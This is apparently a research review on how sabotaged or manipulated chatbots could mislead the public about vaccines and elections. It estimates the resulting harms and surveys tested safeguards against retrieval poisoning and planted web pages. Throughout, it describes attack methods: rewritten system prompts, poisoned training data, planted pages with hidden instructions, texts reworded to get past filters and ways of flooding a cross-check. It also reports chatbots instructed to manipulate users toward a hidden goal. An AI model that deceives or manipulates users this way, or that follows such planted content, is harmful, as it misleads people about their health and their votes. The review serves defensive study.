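Experiments with maths problems found less damage. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to AI feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to no feedback. They tested everyone before and after on the same questions. Learners whose feedback was always right or always wrong improved significantly more than those who had none, but learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not.

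Steinbach and colleagues think that people whose feedback was always wrong noticed the errors and thought harder about the problems. These learners did spend more time on the task and report more confusion than people without feedback, and learners rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. When only half the feedback was wrong, they may have struggled to tell which half. But each group had only about 63 people, so the poor result for half-wrong feedback could be due to chance. (The abstract contradicts itself on whether learners found wrong feedback useful. It says that the group with only wrong feedback rated it the most useful, then that usefulness declined as errors increased.)

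The half-wrong condition is closer to sabotage than the always-wrong one, because students would soon stop trusting a chatbot that got every answer wrong. A careful saboteur would probably plant far fewer errors than either condition contained.

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) also found that people could learn from faulty explanations. Participants practised high-school-level problems with different kinds of help, then answered similar new questions alone. Those who read incorrect AI explanations learned less than those who read correct ones, but more than those who saw only the right answers. The incorrect explanations may have helped because an explanation with an arithmetic error can still show the right method.

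The type of error probably explains much of the difference between these results and those from the statistics tutor. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined 2,389 AI feedback messages on statistics exams and found errors in about 7% of them. Some were easy to spot, such as feedback that brought birds and fish into a question about owners of dogs and cats. Others were convincing but wrong explanations of a concept, which a student could accept as correct. Students can catch an arithmetic slip by redoing the sum, but they have no such quick check for a wrong explanation of what a statistical test means.

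If students caught only 15% of errors like these, a student who read 100 such messages would encounter about seven errors and miss six of them. This is a rough guess because it combines rates from two chatbots and assumes the errors are equally hard to spot.

Knowing the subject helps people notice errors, but it is less clear how much it protects their learning. In the maths experiment, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, but prior knowledge did not significantly change how feedback affected their learning gains. In the statistics experiment, prior knowledge did reduce the fall in practice scores.

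### Warning learners about mistakes

Students can still learn from a chatbot that they know makes mistakes. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) describes a trial of 165 students in which some discussed common misconceptions about Newtonian mechanics with an AI "peer". The researchers told this group that the AI could get up to 40% of questions wrong. The group scored 10.5 percentage points higher on the final test than a control group that had discussed the history of physics. The trial shows that the conversations helped, but not what the warning contributed, because the control group also discussed a different subject.

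Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested the effect of a warning that AI can make mistakes. At a school in Tokyo, 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 practised equations with a cartoon fox called Maddox. One group saw a message saying that Maddox could make mistakes and asking them to think critically about its guidance. The other group saw a message asking them to read its guidance carefully. Both groups received the same hints, all of them correct.

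Pupils who had just read a warning that the tutor was fallible asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. They may have wanted to check what it had told them, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. They made about as many mistakes as the other group and took about as long. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the researchers could not report whether the warning affected learning. They also could not tell whether it helped pupils catch the tutor's errors, because the tutor made none.

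In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effect on learning was mixed. Uncertainty in every reply doesn't help students tell weak answers from sound ones, and some may stop using the chatbot. Shorter replies helped learners spot errors in logic but didn't lead them to check other sources more.

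### Lessons with a slant

None of these experiments tested a course rigged to teach one chosen falsehood. Li and colleagues planted errors, but their aim was to see whether learners would notice. A saboteur might repeat the same false claim across lessons, which could make it more convincing or easier to catch.

Researchers have altered chatbots' replies to students so that the students would encounter plausible errors and learn that AI makes them. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students wrote instructions for their own chatbots. If another model judged the instructions unclear or incoherent, the software rewrote the chatbot's reply to be wrong but still fluent. The students couldn't turn this off, and nothing on the screen told them it was happening.

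AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* describes an experiment that comes closer to a slanted history lesson. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere tested AI-written accounts of two twentieth-century events, including the Seattle general strike of 1919. Some accounts had a bias that came from the model itself, and others had a bias the researchers had requested. The accounts shifted readers' opinions modestly, even when the information was accurate and nobody had told the model to persuade. A school that chose a chatbot with a political slant might therefore influence its pupils without teaching them anything false. But the experiment did not measure what people had learned about the strike.

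Chatbots can also weaken misconceptions. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) recruited 375 people who firmly believed something false about psychology. A chatbot that discussed the person's own misconception weakened it more than a textbook-style correction did, at least at first. They recommend repeating such lessons to sustain the early advantage. In the conspiracy experiments, chatbots strengthened beliefs about as well as they weakened them, so chatbot tutors could perhaps also create misconceptions.

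### From hearing a claim to acting on it

Suppose the county's chatbot tells the parent that the measles vaccine is dangerous for a child with a cold. The boy misses his vaccine because of that answer only if the parent reads it, believes it, decides to cancel and then does cancel. The probability of all four is

P(missed vaccine) = P(hears) × P(believes, having heard) × P(decides, having believed) × P(acts, having decided)

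No probability can be greater than 1, so the result can't exceed the smallest of the four. So a claim will do little harm if hardly anyone reads it, even if it convinces nearly everyone who does.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated how vaccine links on Facebook affected people's intention to get vaccinated. They showed thousands of people headlines from 130 stories about COVID-19 vaccines and measured how each headline changed that intention. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine links that circulated on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

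MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that links flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation did the most harm per view but received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. One mainstream article about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but many people on social media read only headlines.

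CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that vaccine-sceptical links lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated total of 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user if fact-checkers had not flagged them, and by 0.05 points if they had. How strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful predicted its effect, whether or not the headline was true. The percentage-point estimates are extrapolated from the 130 headlines, so they are less certain than the view counts.

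If the same holds for chatbots, and they give accurate but one-sided answers much more often than outright lies, those answers could do more harm in total. Counting false claims would miss most of that harm.

The best evidence on intention comes from Loomba and colleagues (2021), who surveyed 8,000 people in Britain and the United States in September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available there. In each country, they showed 3,000 people misinformation that had recently spread on social media and 1,000 people accurate information. Dunning, in *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*, gives the main results:

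| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Would "definitely" accept a vaccine, before seeing misinformation | 54.1% | 42.5% |
| Fall after seeing it | 6.2 percentage points | 6.4 percentage points |

Scientific-sounding misinformation was more strongly associated with a fall in intention. This makes the false answers in Modi and colleagues' health experiment more worrying, because many included exact figures and invented journal references. Loomba and colleagues found no evidence that people who trusted scientists or health authorities were less affected.

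Someone who moves from "definitely" to "probably" may still turn up for the appointment, so a fall in "definitely" answers doesn't necessarily mean that more people will refuse. Survey participants also had little choice but to look at the posts, whereas people on social media can scroll past.

Neither study tested chatbots. A conversation with a chatbot might persuade a parent more than a headline would, but the parent may see only one reply, while a Facebook user may see the same rumour every day for a month.

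### A chatbot with a secret preference

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind researchers (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured people's beliefs and actions after they talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in separate experiments on health, finance and public policy.

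In the health experiments, participants thought they were trying out a new health platform. They picked a concern, such as poor sleep, and read about two invented supplements. One supposedly brought sleep quickly but could leave a person groggy in the morning, while the other worked slowly with less risk. Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after at least five exchanges with a chatbot that secretly promoted one of them.

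Some participants got a chatbot that was told to use manipulative tactics. Others got one that had the same secret goal but was told not to deceive or invent misinformation. A comparison group had no chatbot and instead read reviews, also one-sided, from an invented focus group.

The chatbot with manipulative instructions got significantly more people to switch to the supplement it promoted than either the other chatbot or the reviews did. The chatbot without those instructions was worse than the reviews at strengthening people's existing preferences.

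The researchers then let participants give up part or all of their bonus for a trial of the supplement they preferred, or ask to consult a health adviser about it. Neither chatbot significantly affected either choice. But in the finance experiments, both chatbots made people more willing to stake bonus money on the investment plan they had chosen, so the method can detect a change in behaviour.

These results don't rule out that a manipulative health chatbot changes behaviour. The comparison group also read one-sided reviews, which were unusually persuasive in the health experiments, so the results show only how much more the chatbots influenced people than slanted reviews did. Gemini's guardrails on health may also have made the chatbot less persuasive, as participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. Wanting to see an adviser is also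 an odd sign of harm, because a good adviser might talk the person out of a bad choice.

The differences between countries are another reason not to infer actions from beliefs. In the health experiments, Indian participants were more likely than the others to spend their bonus or ask for an adviser, even though fewer of them had strengthened their belief. Something besides strength of belief, such as how much the bonus mattered to them, must have affected what they did.

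People may also judge advice by who seems to be giving it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* describes earlier research in which physicians rated a language model's medical replies above those of human physicians for quality and empathy when they did not know who had written them. In several fields, people have been more wary when they knew AI was involved. That research concerned ordinary advice, not false advice, but people might trust a chatbot more if it answers under a health department's logo, because of the department's reputation.

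### From 2,000 questions to 63 missed vaccines

Allen and colleagues' results can be used to estimate roughly how many lost intentions to get vaccinated become missed vaccinations. A fall in intentions of 2.28 percentage points among Facebook's 233 million American users is about 5.3 million people. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content.

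3 million ÷ 5.3 million ≈ 0.56

So if 100 people lost the intention to get vaccinated, about 56 of them did not get the vaccine as a result. This figure is probably too high, since "as many as 3 million" is the top of the estimate, and the researchers may have calculated it differently.

Now suppose that someone sabotages the system prompt of the county's chatbot, and 2,000 parents ask it about the measles vaccine before anyone notices.

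| Step | Assumption | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the vaccine | Invented for this example | 2,000 |
| Get a false answer | 88%, the rate in Modi and colleagues' test | 1,760 |
| Stop definitely planning to vaccinate | 6.4%, the American fall in Loomba and colleagues' survey | 113 |
| Miss the vaccine as a result | 56%, from the calculation above | 63 |

The last two percentages are the least certain. If both were half as large, 16 children would miss the vaccine instead of 63. If a conversation lowered intention twice as much as a social media post, the number would be 126. The 6.4-point fall in intention was for a new vaccine that nobody had yet taken, and parents may have firmer views on one that has been in use for decades. Some of the 63 children would also get the vaccine a few weeks late rather than miss it entirely.

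In a county with 30,000 young children, 63 is about 0.2%. Health officials would probably not notice a difference that small in the county's vaccination rate, although it would matter a great deal to a family whose child caught measles.

### The experiments that ethics rules out

To replace the assumptions in the table with measurements, researchers would have to give some parents false advice about a real vaccine, leave them believing it and see who missed the appointment. No ethics committee should allow that. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm in experiments on people is indefensible, so they used fictitious supplements. They also told participants the truth afterwards and gave them a quiz to check that they understood it.

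Researchers can study real advice when they are not trying to mislead anyone. For example, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested language models as medical assistants in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. But a study of ordinary models can't show how many people would follow a sabotaged one.

Researchers can ethically study only small decisions, such as giving up part of a bonus for a supplement that doesn't exist, so none of the experiments described here followed people from a false chatbot answer to a missed vaccination, an abandoned medicine or a delayed visit to a doctor. With a more serious decision, such as whether to vaccinate a child, people may take more care and ring the clinic before they cancel, or they may be more easily frightened because they have more to lose.

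## Has manipulation of chatbots moved public opinion at large?

Nobody appears to have shown that manipulating chatbots has moved public opinion at large. Reporters and auditors have caught people feeding slanted material to chatbots before elections, but catching an attempt is much easier than tracing a change in a country's opinions or votes back to it. Most attempts would probably have too small an effect for an opinion poll to detect, although a few could have a large one.

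### From one conversation to a whole population

Everyone in a persuasion experiment talks to the chatbot. Most of a country's people never ask a chatbot about the subject, and many who do get a correct answer. A rough estimate of the effect on a population therefore multiplies four numbers:

average shift = A × F × B × L

A is the share of people who ask about the subject, F is the share of answers that are false, B is the belief change in points per false answer, and L is the share of that change that lasts. Suppose, to take invented but plausible figures, that 10% of adults ask, 25% of the answers are false, each false answer raises belief by 12 points, and a third of the rise lasts:

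0.10 × 0.25 × 12 × 1/3 = 0.1 points

Average belief in the claim rises by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, because the 2.5% of people who got a false answer end up about 4 points higher and most people don't change their belief at all. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a pollster would have to survey roughly 1.4 million people before and another 1.4 million after to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Even then, the polls couldn't show that a chatbot had caused it.

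In surveys, about 10% of people say they use chatbots, or plan to, for information on elections or politics. *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a survey in which 9% of respondents planned to use chatbots to research the 2026 US midterms. In Britain, 9% had used them for political information and 4.5% to help decide how to vote.

The 12-point and one-third figures are less certain. The first comes from whole conversations with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The second is roughly the share of a shift in candidate preference that remained after a month in Lin and colleagues' American experiment. One short false answer might change opinions much less.

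The share of false answers depends heavily on what counts as false. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found basic errors at rates as high as 48%. But a wrong closing time for a polling station might stop someone from voting without changing anyone's opinion, and errors that favour opposite sides partly cancel out. To move public opinion, the false answers have to lean one way. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested chatbots with misleading election claims, and no model affirmed them more than 4% of the time. Using 4% instead of 25% lowers the average shift to 0.016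 points.

The effect of chatbots also depends on what people would have read otherwise. In NPR's test of state propaganda, search engines failed completely more often than chatbots did, and the AI answers cited state-linked sites at about the same rate as ordinary search links. Someone who would have found the same falsehood through a search is no worse off for having asked a chatbot. F should therefore be the chatbot's false-claim rate minus the rate of the source it replaced, and for some subjects that difference may be negative.

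### When the result becomes large

| What changes | Calculation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% × 25% × 12 × 1/3 | 0.1 points |
| People vote before the effect fades | 10% × 25% × 12 × 1 | 0.3 points |
| Narrow audience, most of whom ask | 80% × 25% × 12 × 1/3 | 0.8 points |
| Captured operator with many users | 40% × 88% × 12 × 1/3 | 1.4 points |
| Captured operator, just before a vote | 40% × 88% × 12 × 1 | 4.2 points |

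A narrow audience might be the parents at one school who want to know whether it will close. A captured operator either wants to mislead its users or has lost control of its system prompt to someone who does. The 88% is the share of answers that were false when Modi and colleagues rewrote system prompts, and the 40% is invented.

A small shift can still decide a close vote. The pro-Harris chatbot in Lin and colleagues' experiment added 2.1 percentage points to Harris's share. Replacing the 12 points with 2.1 and keeping the other starting figures gives a shift of 0.0175% of voters, or about 1,050 people in an electorate of six million. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. But very few elections are that close, and a saboteur can't reliably predict which ones will be.

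The effect of repeated exposure is harder to calculate because nobody knows how the effects of separate conversations add up. Suppose the same 10% of people ask about the subject once a month for a year, and a quarter of the answers are false each time. If the third of each effect that survives the first month is permanent, the average shift after a year is 1.2 points, twelve times the starting figure. If two thirds of the remaining effect fades every month, the shift levels off at 0.15 points. The experiments described so far followed people up after a single conversation, so they can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

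### Partisan websites in the 2026 midterms

The best-documented attempts to influence an election through chatbots come from the United States in the autumn of 2026. That September, Politico Magazine published an audit by two NewsGuard analysts, which Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes at length. The analysts picked six left-leaning and six right-leaning "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that pose as independent local news outlets, and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues the sites had covered.

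The chatbots cited pink slime sites in 48.2% of 168 answers. In 7.7%, such sites were the only sources cited in the text of the answer. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan. ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%). With so few answers per chatbot, the smaller differences between the others mean little. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, which the analysts thought might be because the left-leaning sites publish more.

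The analysts chose subjects they knew the sites had written about, and many of these may have had little other coverage because they concerned small local races. The 48.2% therefore does not show that pink slime reaches half of the voters who ask a chatbot about the election. It also does not show that half the answers were false, since a partisan site can publish accurate but one-sided stories.

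Five weeks later, Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) described a more coordinated effort. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, had identified 37 websites that mostly promoted Democrats. Ten of them posed as local news outlets, each backing one candidate in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. One, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Democrat Sean McCann. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, it put him at the top of its answer and linked to the Beacon. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in NPR's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). Google's products avoided promoting the sites (Huo, 2026), so developers can apparently limit how much their chatbots promote them.

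NPR couldn't find out who ran the network. The House Democrats' campaign committee and one of the candidates denied involvement. The network got slanted material into ChatGPT's answers, but that doesn't show how many voters in Kalamazoo asked ChatGPT, or whether any of them changed their vote. McCann's result couldn't show that either, because these were close races in which many other things also influenced voters.

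Other real cases also lack evidence of an effect on public opinion. OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had shut down five covert influence operations that used its models, and that none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. Those operations used the models mainly as writing tools and did not tamper with the answers other people got. Grok in July 2025 came closer to a captured operator, but The New York Times measured the rightward shift in the chatbot's answers, not in its users' opinions. Lin and colleagues' experiments in Canada and Poland covered only people they had recruited, so they don't show whether chatbots affected the 2025 elections there.

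Chatbots may have made some election falsehoods less popular. The Brennan Center for Justice, a US legal institute, had researchers pose as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. Lawrence Norden of the center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that every chatbot disputed every theory, even after repeated pushback. Norden had expected sycophancy to make them give in, but they often praised the user's patriotism and then presented the facts. Half of the answers still contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, often a dead link to a government page that the Trump administration had taken down. The theories tested were old and familiar, so the chatbots had plenty of corrections to draw on.

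### Why sceptics expect small effects

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued early on that fears about AI making misinformation more plentiful, convincing and personal were exaggerated. Sceptics say that supply was never the main limit on how much misinformation people consume. Anyone could already write a false story or take a photograph out of context, and most such material goes unread. People who consume a lot of misinformation tend to look for it because it suits what they already think.

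Mass persuasion is also hard. Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They ran nine more experiments, and the average effect was again zero. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) exposed 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout. That result is evidence against the idea that repetition alone produces a large effect, at least for adverts. Voters also hear from family, television and the candidates, and most rarely vote against their usual party.

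Part of this argument doesn't fit manipulated chatbots well. People ask for a chatbot's answer, so it doesn't have to compete for their attention as an advert or a fake video does. In a data void, there may also be few or no other sources to compete with it. But the sceptics' point about demand still applies to A, the share of people who ask.

### Why others are alarmed

Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that generative AI did not cause the widespread catastrophe some people had feared in the 2024 elections, but warn against mistaking that for stability. Far more people use chatbots now, and they use them differently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor. She asked Claude how to vote strategically, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass,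 over Nithya Raman. Nothing suggests that anyone had manipulated this advice, but if someone had, only she would have seen the answer. Allen, Watts and Rand could count how many people saw each vaccine story on Facebook, but outside researchers have no such count for private chatbot conversations.

People may also trust a chatbot's answer more than it deserves. CSIS describes a study in which a language model gave people wrong information. After they used it, the share willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3% and confidence rose from 40% to 76%, while accuracy dropped from 27% to 9%. But trust does not fully explain persuasion, since people who trusted AI more did not consistently change their views more in Costello and colleagues' experiments.

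The strongest reason for alarm is that one model can serve millions of people. Google claims that its AI summaries reach 2.5 billion people a month. Mistakes by friends and relatives largely cancel out, which weakens the sceptics' argument that people hear such mistakes all the time without elections being upended. If 10,000 people each hear from a different friend, and each friend is off by about 5 points in a random direction, the typical error in the group's average is 5 ÷ √10,000, or 0.05 points. If all 10,000 ask the same chatbot and it is off by 5 points, the average of what they hear is also off by 5 points.

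The evidence so far favours the sceptics. The field experiments that support them measured votes and turnout, while the alarming figures come from studies that paid people to talk to a chatbot. The sceptics' case is weakest for a popular chatbot slanted by its own operator, because most of the research on adverts and fake stories concerns messages that rivals can see and answer.

### What the persuasion experiments leave out

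The belief change per false answer probably varies a great deal from person to person, although it appears in the formula as a fixed number. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that experiments rarely measure why. They write about chatbots that debunk false beliefs and explicitly exclude manipulated ones, but most of the research gaps they list apply to both.

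One gap in the evidence concerns what users think a chatbot is. Someone who thinks it draws on all human knowledge may accept an answer that another person dismisses as a company script. Wardle and colleagues read the transcripts of the original debunking experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand and found people who resisted because the chatbot seemed naive, or because they believed liberals had programmed it. "I can't argue with a computer," one wrote. Some of these people may have ended up believing their conspiracy theory more firmly. An average shift of 12 points can hide a group that moved the other way, and a population with a larger share of such people than the experiment had would shift less.

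Experiments also tend to measure attitudes soon after the conversation and seldom record whether people checked what they had heard or changed where they look for information. A false answer that led someone to distrust the county health department could matter long after they had forgotten the claim. The formula above also leaves out what people tell their friends. Wardle and colleagues recommend studies that follow people over time and computer models of how ideas spread through social networks.

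In the debunking study, a one-paragraph prompt produced 1.4 million words of conversation and left the tactics to the model. A different model or a slightly different prompt might persuade more or less, so an effect measured on one chatbot may not carry over to the one a saboteur gains control of. Nearly all of this research has also been done in English and in rich countries, which leaves out many of the places where reliable web pages are scarcest.

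Testing persuasion in ordinary life would fill some of these gaps, but it is hard to do honestly. Researchers used chatbots to persuade people on r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum, without their consent and against the forum's rules. Wardle and colleagues call that research unethical and want an independent board to help judge which subjects researchers should try to persuade people about.

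## Which safeguards built into chatbots have been tested?

Researchers have tested safeguards at every stage of building a chatbot, from its training data to its refusals. Most reduce false answers, often by a third to a half, but few come close to eliminating them. Two safeguards had larger effects, an instruction to use only accurate claims and a model that mostly refused to argue for falsehoods. But an operator who wants to mislead people can delete the instruction and switch to a different model.

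### Checking answers against known medical facts

The obvious defence against data poisoning is to remove false text before training. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* points out that training sets are so large that having experts screen them would be impractical and far too expensive. Dropping unreliable sources altogether would discard a lot of text, much of it presumably accurate. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, about 27% of the medical concepts in the training set that Alber and colleagues poisoned came from unmoderated web sources.

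Alber and colleagues therefore checked the model's answers instead. They used a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Software picks out the medical claims in an answer, looks for a matching link for each one in the graph, and flags the answer if any claim has no match. The software doesn't need information about the model's training data, so it can check any model.

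The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, a measure called recall. Of the answers it flagged, 81.3% were harmful, which is called precision. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The review gives an F1 score of 85.7%. (With that score and that recall, precision should be 80.3%, so one of the figures is probably a slip.)

These are good results, but precision depends on how common harmful answers are. If half of the answers in the test were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 21% of the sound ones. At that rate, if the county health department's chatbot gave 1,000 answers and ten were false, the check would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 210 of the other 990. Staff who had to read nearly 220 flagged answers to find nine false ones might soon stop reading them.

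The check also works only for facts in the graph. A true claim about a newly approved treatment might look false, and no medical database records whether a fridge broke at the Harlow Road clinic. Claims about politics and current events are even harder to check, because the facts change daily and people dispute many of them.

Other checks look for signs that a model is guessing. One measures whether the model's answers agree in meaning when it is given the same question several times. Another has the model draft an answer and then check each claim in it, which cut the average number of false items from 2.95 to 0.68 in a test that asked for lists. Both were designed for ordinary errors. They are probably weaker against poisoning, because a model that has thoroughly learned a planted claim may repeat it every time and confirm it when asked to check.

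### Restricting a chatbot to trusted sources

An operator can prevent most planted web pages from reaching a chatbot by limiting its searches to vetted documents. The University of Iceland tested the drawbacks of doing this before the country's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* describes how the university's public information service answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from the open web. Five experts then reviewed many of the answers.

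The experts flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed (35%), nearly always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the vetted articles, which dated from 2011 to 2013, far less often and only for being out of date. But the model declined to answer questions those articles didn't cover, and it answered many more questions with web search. The county would also have to choose between vetted sources and web search, since parents couldn't learn about a vaccine recall announced that morning from a chatbot limited to the clinic handbook.

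A compromise is to let the chatbot search the whole web but ask it to prefer certain sites. When the Icelandic researchers put a list of trusted sites in the system prompt, the share of citations that went to those sites rose from 12% to 21%. In the main test, which also used such a list, the chatbot never cited RÚV, the national broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

Software could enforce the list by discarding every page not on it, but this would also discard good pages that nobody had thought to list. The researchers are also wary of this remedy because a public body would be deciding what citizens may learn from.

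Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a gentler method. The software multiplies each page's similarity score by a number for the reliability of its type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

In a collection of 120 health documents, the average number of suitable documents among the top five results rose from 2.4 to 3.6 (from 48% to 72%).

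In the earlier invented example, the planted blog post scored 0.80 on the question about spoiled vaccines, ahead of the clinic handbook at 0.60 and the hospital leaflet at 0.38. If blogs get a λ of 0.5 and official pages get 1, the post's score falls to 0.40. This puts it in second place, but it is still one of the three pages the model reads and the only one that mentions a fridge. A λ of 0.3 would remove the post, but it would also remove a parent's blog that truthfully reported a broken fridge.

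The method needs labels that identify low-credibility sources, and the test supplied them. On the open web, a partisan site that poses as a local newspaper might get a real newspaper's λ.

### Filtering and cross-checking pages

Other defences check the web page itself. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one unreliable page to genuine search results for each of 300 questions. The pages covered five kinds of harm, including misinformation, hidden instructions and advertising. When software simply handed the results to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 90.5% of cases the model gave the kind of harmful answer the page was designed to produce.

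The researchers then used GPT-4.1-mini to filter the pages before a chatbot saw them. This cut two chatbots' failures by roughly half, although the filter caught only 44.2% of the bad pages. Most of the pages it caught were fairly obvious because nobody had tried to disguise them, so a careful attacker would probably get more through.

A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites had little effect. GPT-4.1-mini could often recognise an unreliable page when that was its only task, but it still relied on such pages when answering a question. This is a good reason to screen pages in a separate step.

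Making the model search more also helped. When GPT-4.1-mini could decide how many searches to run, it failed about 74% of the time whether its limit was three or nine, because it often stopped early. When the researchers made it use all its searches, failures fell to 50% with three and 37% with nine. This fits Shah and Ozgur's finding that models barely searched more after retrieving a false article. But the researchers planted only one false page, in the results of the first search. On a topic with few other sources, eight more searches might find nothing to contradict it.

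An attacker who knows how a filter works can word a text to get past it. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, tested a three-layer filter against texts reworded to get past one of its layers. These attacks succeeded 32% of the time when another layer, in which a model checks the documents for consistency, was off. Turning that layer on cut the success rate to 15% and raised accuracy by 18 points, but it added 16 to 19 seconds to each question, which some users might not wait for.

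*RAGuard* (2026) describes a different cross-check, in which the software writes an answer from all the retrieved pages, then writes it again with each page left out in turn, so five pages require six answers. It flags a page if leaving that page out substantially changes the answer's meaning or makes the model more certain.

This measures how much a page influences the answer, not whether the page is true. If an attacker fills all five places with the same claim, as Zou and colleagues did, leaving out any one page should barely change the answer. If four pages are planted and one is correct, the software might flag the correct one. The only page that answers an obscure question will also have a large influence, whether it is right or wrong.

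*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses wording to look for planted texts. A small model drafts a separate answer from each retrieved text, and the software looks for texts that share many words with the question and the draft. A close match is suspicious because attackers often write planted texts to fit one question, but a health department's question-and-answer page may match just as closely.

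### Telling a model to argue only with accurate claims

A truth constraint takes only a few sentences in the system prompt. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), the July version of the paper on the conspiracy experiments, reports a test of one. In Study 3, 818 people talked to the same standard GPT-4o as in Study 2. The only change was to the system prompt, which no longer allowed invented evidence and instructed the chatbot to be both accurate and persuasive.

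| | Study 2: lying allowed | Study 3: truth constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change when the chatbot argued for the theory | +11.9 points | +4.6 points |
| Belief change when it argued against the theory | −12.9 points | −11.0 points |
| Conversations in which it argued for the theory as instructed | 97% | 85% |
| Share of its claims for the theory that were false | 22.8% | 5.9% |

The last row includes only checkable claims that supported the theory, and a claim counts as false if the AI fact-checker scored it below 40 out of 100. The constraint weakened the misleading chatbot but did not clearly weaken the honest one, since the small drop in debunking could easily be due to chance.

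Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the chatbot didn't do as it was told. The researchers read 60 of these and found that it had often begun to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In such conversations, belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. If x is the average change in the other 85.2% of conversations, then

0.852 × x + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

so x is about 7.8 points. The constraint therefore lowered the effect from 11.9 to about 7.8 points even when the chatbot argued for the theory, and the conversations in which it didn't took off roughly another 3. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to non-compliance, but by this rough calculation weaker arguments contributed at least as much.

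Even a chatbot that mostly told the truth raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 7.8 points, which is a large effect. The constraint applies to each claim but not to the overall conclusion, so the chatbot could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggest something false. In the quarter of constrained conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 5.1 points.

Comparing the two studies is less reliable than comparing groups within a single experiment, because the researchers recruited the participants separately and those in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average. The researchers also hadn't registered the analysis in advance. However, debunking worked about as well in both groups, so the age difference probably doesn't explain why promotion became so much weaker. Another model might not follow the same instruction as well as GPT-4o did.

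### Warning a model that its input may be wrong

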